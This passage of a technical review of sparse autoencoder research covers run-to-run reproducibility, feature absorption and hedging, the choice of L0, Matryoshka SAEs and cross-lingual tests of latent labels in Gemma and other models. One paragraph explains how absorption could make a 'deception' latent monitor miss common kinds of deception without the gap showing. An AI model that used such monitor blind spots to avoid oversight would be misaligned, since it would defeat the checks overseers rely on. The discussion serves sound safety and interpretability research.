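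The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as *k* rose, and it increased with longer training. ReLU SAEs agreed with each other much more than TopK SAEs did, which explains much of the 94% that Leask and colleagues found.

Agreement between runs is necessary, but it does not show that a dictionary is correct. If the sparsity penalty favours a single "blue square" feature over separate "blue" and "square" features, it will do so with every seed, and all the runs may learn the same wrong dictionary.

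### What recurs when single latents do not

When a latent does not reappear in a second run, the second SAE may have missed that part of the model's activations or covered it with different latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a latent with a similar decoder direction.

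On average, a latent appeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to that figure. About half were stable by the study's definition (appearing in at least 95% of the other runs), and 10% were unstable (appearing in at most 5%). The overlap looks higher than in Pythia partly because the dictionaries were half the size and only the decoder directions had to match.

The method of enforcing sparsity made a large difference, as these results for GPT-2 dictionaries of 16,384 latents show.

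| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most reproducible but reconstructs worst, so researchers who choose the SAE with the best reconstruction will tend to get a less reproducible one. But a dictionary can be made more stable with little loss in reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues did this by pooling latents from several runs, keeping those that recurred most and training the result a little further.

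Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable latents did, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their rarity.

Gerasimov and colleagues think that many unstable latents are alternative descriptions of the same thing. Suppose a model stores several features in one plane. Many different pairs of directions can describe every point in that plane, so two runs may learn different pairs. No latent in the first run then has a match in the second, although both runs cover the plane. In artificial data with 100 features, 20 of them confined to a plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only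 about a quarter of the time.

GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. The unstable latents of one run spanned a subspace that also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. But this subspace had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, out of 768. Any two subspaces that large overlap a good deal, so the result is much less specific than the plane in the artificial data. A classifier gives somewhat better evidence. It was trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one run and did almost as well on another, so instability is concentrated in particular regions of the activation space. The study doesn't claim that all unstable latents arise this way.

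When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million tokens to 10 billion, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using the same strict test as Paulo and Belrose. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the reference was 2% after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so a researcher who stops training when reconstruction stops improving may stop long before the latents have settled.

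A looser test, requiring only that the encoder and decoder pairings agree on a partner, would already have matched 67% of the BatchTopK latents at 5 million tokens. But partners with moderate similarity can have little in common. In one ReLU example, a latent for medical words, particularly about cancer, had a partner that was active on mathematical expressions and code.

The one-step encoder may be part of the problem. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced it during training with a slower search for the best values on each input. On GPT-2, Pythia and two vision models, matched latents from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84. This was 18% higher than the average of six kinds of SAE, but only 2% higher than the best of them. The latent values improved more, by 13% over the best alternative. The search requires more compute during training, and the researchers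 have tried it only on small models.

In artificial data, where the true features are known, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how well runs agreed and how well they recovered those features' directions. This supports checking several seeds, although the artificial features occurred independently, so the SAEs would have gained little by combining them.

Their method also shows that agreement across seeds and agreement across sizes can come apart. On CLIP, a vision model, one latent for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponded to six in a dictionary four times as large, for things like fur, tails and puppies. Ordinary ReLU and TopK SAEs kept almost the same retriever latent at both sizes. The more reproducible method was the one that split the concept. (L0 also rose between the two dictionaries, from 32 to 128, so size may not be the only cause.)

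Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still activate different latents on the same input. If a dictionary has latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", an encoder can describe a blue square exactly with one latent or with two. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that for some dictionaries this can happen even when both encoders reconstruct equally well. They also gave conditions under which different runs must nearly agree. Among other conditions, the reconstruction must be accurate, latents that are active together must have sufficiently distinct directions, and no two latents can always occur together.

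### The case for stable features

Most of these results count against the 2023 conjecture. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a similar claim in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, using a proof and experiments.

Peng and colleagues assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most *K* feature directions from a much larger set of *M*, and that the directions are distinct enough for the vector to determine which features are active. They also assume that the features occur in every combination and at freely varying strengths. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would need at least twice as many of them active on some inputs. The paper calls the features atomic for this reason.

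The coloured shapes seem to contradict this, since each object needed only one active latent in the dictionary of nine but two in the dictionary of six. However, a combined latent gives a lower loss only when its parts come in nearly fixed proportions, and the loss can be much higher when they don't. If an object has strength 3 in "blue" and 1 in "square", the separate latents reconstruct it exactly, with a total activity of 4. A "blue square" latent can at best reconstruct it as 2 of each, which leaves a squared error of 2. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.40 for the separate latents and 2.28 for the combined one. Much of the disagreement between the two papers is about whether fixed or varying proportions are more typical of real models.

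A real SAE has fewer latents than the model has features, and its reconstructions are imperfect. Peng and colleagues deal with this case in what they call the recovery principle: as dictionaries grow, they recover more and more of the features, starting with the most common ones. More exactly, a dictionary with *m* latents recovers feature *i* if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features beyond the *m* most common, and C is a constant. The features that don't fit in the dictionary disturb the learning of those that do, so a feature has to be common enough to stand out against all of them together. The result resembles the frequency rule for Claude 3 Sonnet, but comes from a proof.

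Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the *n*th most common feature is proportional to 1/n^α, with α above 1, the number of features that the theorem guarantees grows as m^(1 − 1/α), where m is the dictionary size. When α is 2, a dictionary has to be four times as large to guarantee twice as many features. As α approaches 1, the value in Zipf's law, the growth disappears. In their simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

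The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will have matches in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both texts. A large enough dictionary should also contain both a general concept and its special cases, even if the general concept was missing from a smaller one.

To test them, Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 latents to 131,072, on the embeddings of 90 million texts. They increased *k* with dictionary size, from 32 for the four smallest to 128 for the two largest.

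The results largely supported the first prediction. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. Comparing the latents' activity on texts instead of their directions gave 60% and 66%. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five different collections of text. One pair separated the datasets built from Wikipedia from those that weren't. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another collection. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, gave a median of 1% and never more than 15%, so similarity between the collections doesn't fully explain the overlap. But at least four in ten latents had no match in every comparison,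 which is consistent with cases like the Pile dictionary that lacked a clean latent for harmful requests.

The third prediction is the most surprising, because feature splitting seems to go in only one direction. Peng and colleagues used hierarchies of cities, biological species and letter prefixes, all with known answers. On average, the dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents were best at every level of all three hierarchies. For the prefix "a" in Gemini, the general latent disappeared and then came back. The table shows how often the best latent for "a" was active on four longer prefixes that begin with "a".

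| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Their explanation can be illustrated with pets. If the dictionary has room for only one pet-related latent, the best choice is a general "pet" latent. If it has room for two, the best choice is "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single latent is active on all pets. With room for three, it can have "pet", "dog" and "cat". Peng and colleagues call the mixed latents molecules. In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the "ab" latent pointed mostly along the largest dictionary's "ab" direction, with a smaller contribution from "a". On this account, GPT-2's Einstein latent could also be a molecule, combining something specific to Einstein with some of "scientist".

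Leask and colleagues describe latents from a large dictionary as sums of latents like those in a small one. Peng and colleagues do the reverse, describing latents from small dictionaries as sums of latents from their largest one, which they use as a stand-in for the true features. Related directions can often be written either way, so neither decomposition can show by itself which set is more basic or settle what the Einstein latent is made of. The prefix results are more convincing because the researchers knew the right answer beforehand.

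The theorem requires the dictionary to have exactly as many active latents per input as the model has active features, and nobody knows that number for a real model. Simulations suggest some room for error. But in the experiments, the general latent for "a" stopped vanishing when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries the same *k* as the largest ones. They conclude that feature splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. They also suspect that Anthropic's Sonnet dictionaries were too sparse, which would explain why latents for different places in San Francisco had such similar directions.

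### How far both sets of results can be true

The headline figures conflict less than they seem to. Seventy per cent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary that Peng and colleagues trained. The 30% that Paulo and Belrose found for Llama is about 39,000 of 131,072 latents. A dictionary can have a stable core of common features and many rare ones that change from run to run. Activation frequencies support this. In Pythia, most of the very active latents recurred in every run, and Gerasimov and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-2. A search for a common concept should therefore give similar results in any decent dictionary, while a search for a rare one depends partly on luck.

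The 70% figure probably overstates the support for the theory slightly. At a threshold of 0.7, a "blue" latent in a small dictionary counts as matched by a "blue square" latent in a larger one, since their similarity is 0.71. Comparing the latents' activity is a better test. If three colours and three shapes are equally common, and each latent is either on or off, the activity of "blue" and "blue square" has a correlation of only 0.5, so they don't match. The figures of 60% and 66% are therefore more reliable, and they are still high.

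The two papers may be describing combined latents under different conditions. Leask and colleagues made their dictionaries 128 times larger while L0 hardly changed, and Peng and colleagues would expect such dictionaries to contain many combined latents. Peng and colleagues expect these to split into separate latents in their own dictionaries, which have up to four times as many active latents. Both papers could be right, in which case the usual advice to train a bigger dictionary is incomplete unless it also calls for a suitable L0.

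Paulo and Belrose found that different runs agreed less when *k* was raised. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, with the unstable share rising from 5% to 12% as *k* went from 32 to 80. This fits poorly with the theory that dictionaries go wrong mainly because too few latents are active, since raising *k* should then make runs agree more. The extra active latents may be rare ones that the training data barely constrain, or *k* may already have been too high for GPT-2 and Pythia, but we can't tell which from either study.

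The evidence for the theory also comes from only two models, both used to produce embeddings. An embedding summarises a whole passage so that a search system can compare it with others, whereas the activations inside GPT-2 or Llama change with every token and are used to predict the next one. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on such activations next. The most direct test would be to train GPT-2 dictionaries whose L0 grows with their size and check whether the Einstein latent still splits into "scientist" and "Germany".

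## Gemma 2: a "starts with S" latent that ignores the word "short"

A latent can recur at every dictionary size and with every seed and still be inactive on some of the inputs it seems to represent. For example, the latent for the prefix "a" in one of Peng and colleagues' smaller dictionaries was mostly inactive on "ab". Such gaps are hard to notice for most concepts because nobody has a complete list of examples. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) chose the first letter of a word as their concept because anyone can list the words that start with a given letter.

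### The first-letter test

A language model receives "dog" as a single token, not as three letters, so it can name the first letter only if it has learned that this token starts with D. Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They recorded the activation vector at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, keeping the rest for testing.

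They then looked for the same information in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. Usually, one or two latents were clearly more similar to the probe than the rest.

The researchers scored each latent as a classifier. Precision is the share of its activations that fall on the right words, recall is the share of the right words on which it is active, and the F1 score combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score. No SAE matched the probes. At low L0, the latents were rarely active on a wrong word but missed many right ones, while at high L0 they were active on most of the right words and many wrong ones. The best average scores came at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second,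 though the best value varied by letter.

The probes learned from labelled examples and the SAEs did not, so some gap in performance is unsurprising. But that doesn't explain why a latent would work on nearly all the words that start with a given letter and fail completely on a few.

### Latents 6510 and 1085

In one of the 16,000-latent dictionaries, trained on layer 3 with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a good "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score of 0.81. Yet it does not activate on "short", a word that the probe classifies correctly and that Gemma can spell. Latent 1085 activates instead. It also activates on "SHORT" and other variants, and its examples suggest that it represents this one word.

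Latent 1085 also contains some of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but on "short" it is about five times as active as latent 6510 is on other S words. It therefore adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 normally would.

To find out whether this small component matters, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents one at a time and measured how far Gemma's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in the activations so that it couldn't affect the result. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. When they removed the S probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect almost disappeared. So Gemma's answer depended on the S component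 of latent 1085, not on anything else the latent stores about "short".

The failure comes from the SAE's dictionary rather than from Gemma. The probe works on "short" because Gemma represents the word's first letter much as it does for other S words. The SAE encodes that information in a latent where one wouldn't expect to find it. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They counted a word as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, none of the main latents for its letter activated, and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest ablation effect. The absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0.

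This count is probably too low, because it leaves out words on which the main latent is weakly active and words whose first letter is represented by several latents together. It also can't be extended past layer 17, because by then Gemma has copied the letter to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating anything at the original word has little effect.

The researchers also tried to change Gemma's answers by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and raising the latent for another letter to its usual value. In the best SAEs this had a substantial effect on average, but the answer switched completely for some words and didn't change at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since zeroing a latent that is already inactive does nothing, but it may not be the only cause.

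### Why training favours absorption

Suppose *s* is the direction for "starts with S" and *h* is the direction for whatever is specific to the word "short". Both have length one, they are at right angles, and each has strength 1 when present. The activation for "snake" is then *s*, and the activation for "short" is *s* + *h*. A dictionary with one latent for each direction reconstructs "short" exactly, with both latents at 1 and a total activity of 2.

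The dictionary can also reconstruct it exactly with one active latent, if the "short" latent's decoder direction lies halfway between *s* and *h*. That latent needs a value of √2, so the total activity falls to about 1.41. The encoder directions that achieve this are

"starts with S" latent: s − h

"short" latent: √2 × h

On "snake", the first latent ("starts with S") is 1 and the second is 0. On "short", the −*h* in the first latent's encoder direction cancels the *s*, so the first latent is 0 and the second is √2. The first latent's decoder direction is still exactly *s*, so someone who inspected only the decoder would find nothing wrong.

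Absorption lets one latent fire on "short" instead of two, just as a "blue square" latent can replace separate "blue" and "square" latents. But covering every combination of colour and shape takes extra latents, and absorption takes none. "Short" always occurs with "starts with S", so the SAE doesn't need a latent for "short" alone. Even a dictionary with exactly one latent for every feature will therefore tend to absorb.

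Chanin and colleagues prove a slightly different version, in which decoder directions can have any length and the cost on "short" falls from 2 to 1. They describe the degree of absorption by a number δ between 0 and 1. The "starts with S" latent's encoder direction is *s* − δ*h*, and the "short" latent's decoder direction is *h* + δ*s*. Reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the average sparsity penalty from the two latents is proportional to

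P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(parent only)

where the parent is the general feature, here "starts with S", and the child is the specific one. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises, so training can reach full absorption in small steps, each of which lowers the loss. This happens however rare the child is, provided it occurs at all. A TopK SAE has no such penalty but absorbs for the same reason that it favours combined latents.

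The researchers confirmed this in artificial data with four features and an SAE with four latents. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, still on 5% of inputs. The common feature's latent stopped responding when both were present, and the rarer feature's latent took on the direction of both. The other two features were unaffected.

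In real models, a feature's strength varies. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary a little, absorption became partial, as in these examples.

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent can only add the parent and child features in a fixed proportion, so the parent latent stays weakly active to make up the difference. When the child feature occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's activation was 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both features.

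Peng and colleagues' defence of SAEs assumes that features occur in every combination and at freely varying strengths. A strict hierarchy violates the first assumption, because a child feature never occurs without its parent. In the artificial data, relaxing either restriction slightly weakened absorption but did not remove it. A higher L0 also reduced absorption in Gemma Scope, much as it restored general latents in Peng and colleagues' dictionaries.

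### How the fault escapes notice

The top-activating examples for latent 6510 are all words beginning with S, so a labelling model will describe it as "words starting with S", which is a reasonable summary of those examples. More top-activating examples would never include "short", because the latent doesn't activate on it.

Scoring the label doesn't help much either. Checking whether the latent's activations fit the label measures precision, and latent 6510 would score well. Random passages where the latent is inactive would seldom contain an absorbed word, and any that did would lower the score only slightly, without revealing the pattern. To measure recall, a researcher has to collect examples of the concept without using the latent to find them.

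Chanin and colleagues name deception and bias as areas where this matters most. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when a "deception" latent is active, and the dictionary also has a latent for phishing emails. Training then favours a "deception" latent that does not activate on phishing emails. Only cases common enough in the training text to have their own latent can be absorbed, so the monitor could miss familiar kinds of deception while catching unusual ones. Checking whether its alarms were correct would not reveal the missed cases. Similarly, ablating a general "gender bias" latent might leave a model's assumptions about nurses unchanged.

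The evidence so far is about spelling, where the hierarchy has no exceptions, since every instance of "short" starts with S. Deception is a much vaguer category, so absorption might well be only partial. Partial absorption would still be a problem for a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold, because a weakly active latent might not reach it.

The SAE arguably hasn't lost any information, since the S direction is still present in latent 1085. Chanin and colleagues suggest using absorption to discover which concepts are special cases of others, because it leaves a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. But someone who searches the labels for "deception" and stops after finding one convincing latent could still miss cases that other latents have absorbed.

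### Too few latents

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe an opposite fault in small ones. If two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent will mix in some of the other feature.

Their simplest example is an SAE with a single latent. The data contain a parent feature and a child feature that appears in a fifth of the inputs with the parent. Ideally the latent would represent only the parent, but the trained latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. Suppose 100 inputs have the parent and 20 of those also have the child. A latent that points exactly along the parent reconstructs 80 inputs perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on each of the other 20, for a total of 20. If the latent tilts a quarter of the way towards the child, the error is about 0.06 on each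 of the 80 and 0.53 on each of the 20, for a total of 15.3, so the mixed latent has a lower loss even though it reconstructs none of the inputs perfectly.

If the two features seldom occur together, the latent takes on a negative amount of the missing one. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent hedging between features with only a loose positive correlation, but not in the other two cases, because mixing the features there doesn't make the latent active more often.

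| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in the training loss | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAE without the extra latents. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a missing feature, it should shift once that feature gets its own latent. They measured how much of the shift lay along the new latents, minus the amount expected by chance. Hedging was far more severe in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but some remained even at 65,536, the largest size they tried.

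In one case, a new latent responded to style sheets linked in web pages. The old latent that changed most was for "rel", the HTML attribute that such links use. The "rel" latent had apparently also been representing some of the style-sheet concept, which would have been hard to tell from its examples.

Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm, because any realistic dictionary has fewer latents than the model has features, and most features are correlated with others. No dictionary size avoids both hedging and absorption. A larger dictionary hedges less, though still to some extent, and absorbs more.

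### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have enough latents to represent every feature and still learn the wrong directions if too few of them can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0, the number of latents active at once, has a correct value. Researchers usually treat it as a matter of preference, a trade-off between a simpler description and a more accurate one.

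Their artificial data had 50 correlated features, with 11 active on an average input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures of features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, containing positive amounts of features that tend to occur with its own feature and negative amounts of features that tend not to. They suggest that in an SAE trained on a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

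The SAE with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE with exactly the right directions and restricted it to the same L0, and its error was 4.88. The standard comparison, reconstruction at equal sparsity, would therefore favor the incorrect SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove, for a simplified SAE, that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the loss when some inputs have more active features than the SAE can use, so training that started from the correct dictionary would move away from it.

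The direction in which L0 changes during training also matters. An SAE that started with too many active latents and came down to an L0 of 11 learned the right features, but one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully learned them.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check. Mixed latents share components, which makes their decoder directions more alike. They therefore train SAEs at several values of L0 and compute the average similarity, ignoring sign, between all pairs of decoder directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents were also best at detecting known concepts at roughly that L0. They estimate that the correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma is 200 to 250. Most public SAEs have an L0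 below 100.

The check is better at ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low than at finding the best one, because the similarity often stays nearly flat over a wide range. There may be no single best value. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed, so L0 may have been too low for the first group and too high for the second. The first-letter latents did best at much lower values, around 25 to 100, although those came from a different kind of SAE. Still, the result independently supports Peng and colleagues' view that allowing too few active latents distorts a dictionary. It could also help explain why steering with latents often disappoints, since adding a mixed latent to the activations pushes the model towards several concepts and away from others.

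A strong sparsity penalty can also erase specific concepts and leave only the general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, work out when this happens for a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its members. (They call this absorption as well, although here the general latent takes over from the specific ones.) If *k* members are active together, each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, and each active latent costs λ, then a single "fruit" latent is cheaper than separate ones when

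λ > α² × k/(k − 1)

With three active fruits and α at 0.5, the separate latents give a loss of 3λ. The shared latent gives a loss of λ plus an error of 3 × 0.25, which is lower once λ exceeds 0.375. In artificial data, the switch to the shared latent came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once, each containing the previous one. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest used the first 2,048 latents, the next used the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Each has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and the loss is the sum of their errors:

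loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes in a later group. The smallest dictionary doesn't include the "short" latent, so if the "starts with S" latent didn't activate on "short", the reconstruction would lack the S direction. Absorption would still reduce activity in the full dictionary, but it would increase the error in the smallest one. This protection requires "starts with S" to be in an earlier group than "short". If both were in the same group, every nested dictionary would have both or neither, and absorption would again reduce activity without increasing the error.

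On the first-letter test at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. But explained variance fell from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. On most measures they improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs often got worse.

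Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names and a general one that still activated on them.

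These results are good evidence that absorption comes from the training objective and isn't inherent in sparse dictionaries. But the inner dictionaries are small, which makes them prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption partly in exchange for more hedging.

They also found that the two faults can cancel each other. Absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent latent's encoder direction and hedging adds some, so the right weight on the inner dictionaries' losses can balance them. In artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary's loss about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one's produced the best results on several measures, and absorption stayed low. Higher weights did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, and the researchers could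 not explain why. They also showed that no single weight can balance the two faults for every feature.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same ones appear when the random seed or L0 changes.

### Masking and other remedies

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) change the text rather than the SAE. They replace 30% of the tokens with "..." before the language model processes them, then train a Matryoshka SAE on the resulting activations. This is meant to separate concepts that usually occur together, so that the SAE is less likely to merge them.

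The table shows their absorption scores for Gemma 2 2B, on a scale where 100 would mean no absorption.

| L0 | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

On Gemma 2, masking helps when L0 is low and slightly hurts when it is high. Doubling L0 from 20 to 40 without masking improves the score more than masking does at 20, so a researcher who can accept more active latents may not need masking. On Pythia 160M, masking improved the score at every L0. At the lowest L0, the score rose from 86.1 to 88.5 and explained variance fell by about one percentage point. Classifiers trained on the latents also did better on unfamiliar data with masking, by 1.5 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma, but probes on the original activations still outperformed them.

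It isn't obvious why masking should help with first letters. Hiding the neighbouring words can separate concepts that share a context, but "short" and "starts with S" are properties of the same token, so changing the words around it can't separate them.

Other proposals build the hierarchy into the SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the one-step encoder with matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the earlier ones didn't. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), this method captures hierarchical structure in artificial data that ordinary SAEs miss.

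*Tree SAE* (2026) learns explicit links between parent and child latents, which requires a way to identify related latents. Earlier work looked for pairs in which the parent is active whenever the child is. *Tree SAE* shows that this test is too easy to pass, because a latent that is active very often will seem to be the parent of many unrelated ones. On an ordinary SAE, the test can also miss latents that are related. Latent 6510 ("starts with S") is inactive exactly where latent 1085 ("short") is active, so the test would not link them.

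## Gemma 3: labels that fail when only the language or script changes

Chanin and colleagues could notice that a latent ignored "short" because words that start with S are easy to list. Researchers can't list every sentence about political leaders, but they can still test the label "political leaders", because a latent for that concept should be active on both a sentence and its translation. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran such tests with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert the Cyrillic exactly into the Latin, so Karne could change a sentence's script without changing its words.

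### One sentence in four forms

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of news, educational and travel writing with professional translations. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, and Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script. Every version also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of about the same length, which makes 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers corrected 4% of the English ones, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian.

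Karne studied Gemma 3 27B using SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, the successor to the collection in which Chanin and colleagues found absorption. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and an L0 between 10 and 20. At every layer, Karne recorded which latents were active on the last token of each text, usually a full stop. Karne then measured the overlap between two texts by dividing the number of latents active on both by the number active on at least one. For example, two texts with 20 active latents each, 11 of them shared, have an overlap of 11/29, or 0.38.

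| Texts compared | What differs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic and Latin Serbian | Script | 0.73 |
| English and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Cyrillic Serbian and Russian | Language | 0.50 |
| English and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English and unrelated Russian | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

The overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase was three times that between unrelated sentences, and it reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Since the paraphrases share only their meaning, Gemma evidently represents some of that meaning in the same way in both languages, and the SAEs have latents for it. The overlap was lower in Llama 3.1 8B, which was tested with a different kind of SAE, but the pattern was similar.

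### Same meaning, inactive latent

The overlaps describe whole sets of latents, so Karne tested individual labels by pairing each sentence with the latents that were active on both its English original and its Russian paraphrase. Such a latent probably responds to something in the meaning. Karne then looked up each latent's label in Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents, and had another model discard labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language. Neuronpedia has labels for four of the layers, and between 1,072 and 2,236 pairs remained at each.

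If the label is right, the latent should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. Karne counts a miss whenever it isn't:

miss rate = (pairs where the latent is inactive on the new version) / (all pairs)

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Latin Serbian | Cyrillic Serbian | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
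| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the latents missed Serbian 30% of the time on average, about four times as often as they missed a rewording in English. They missed Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as the same words in Latin script. Both gaps grow with depth, and at layer 16 the difference between the scripts is within the margin of error.

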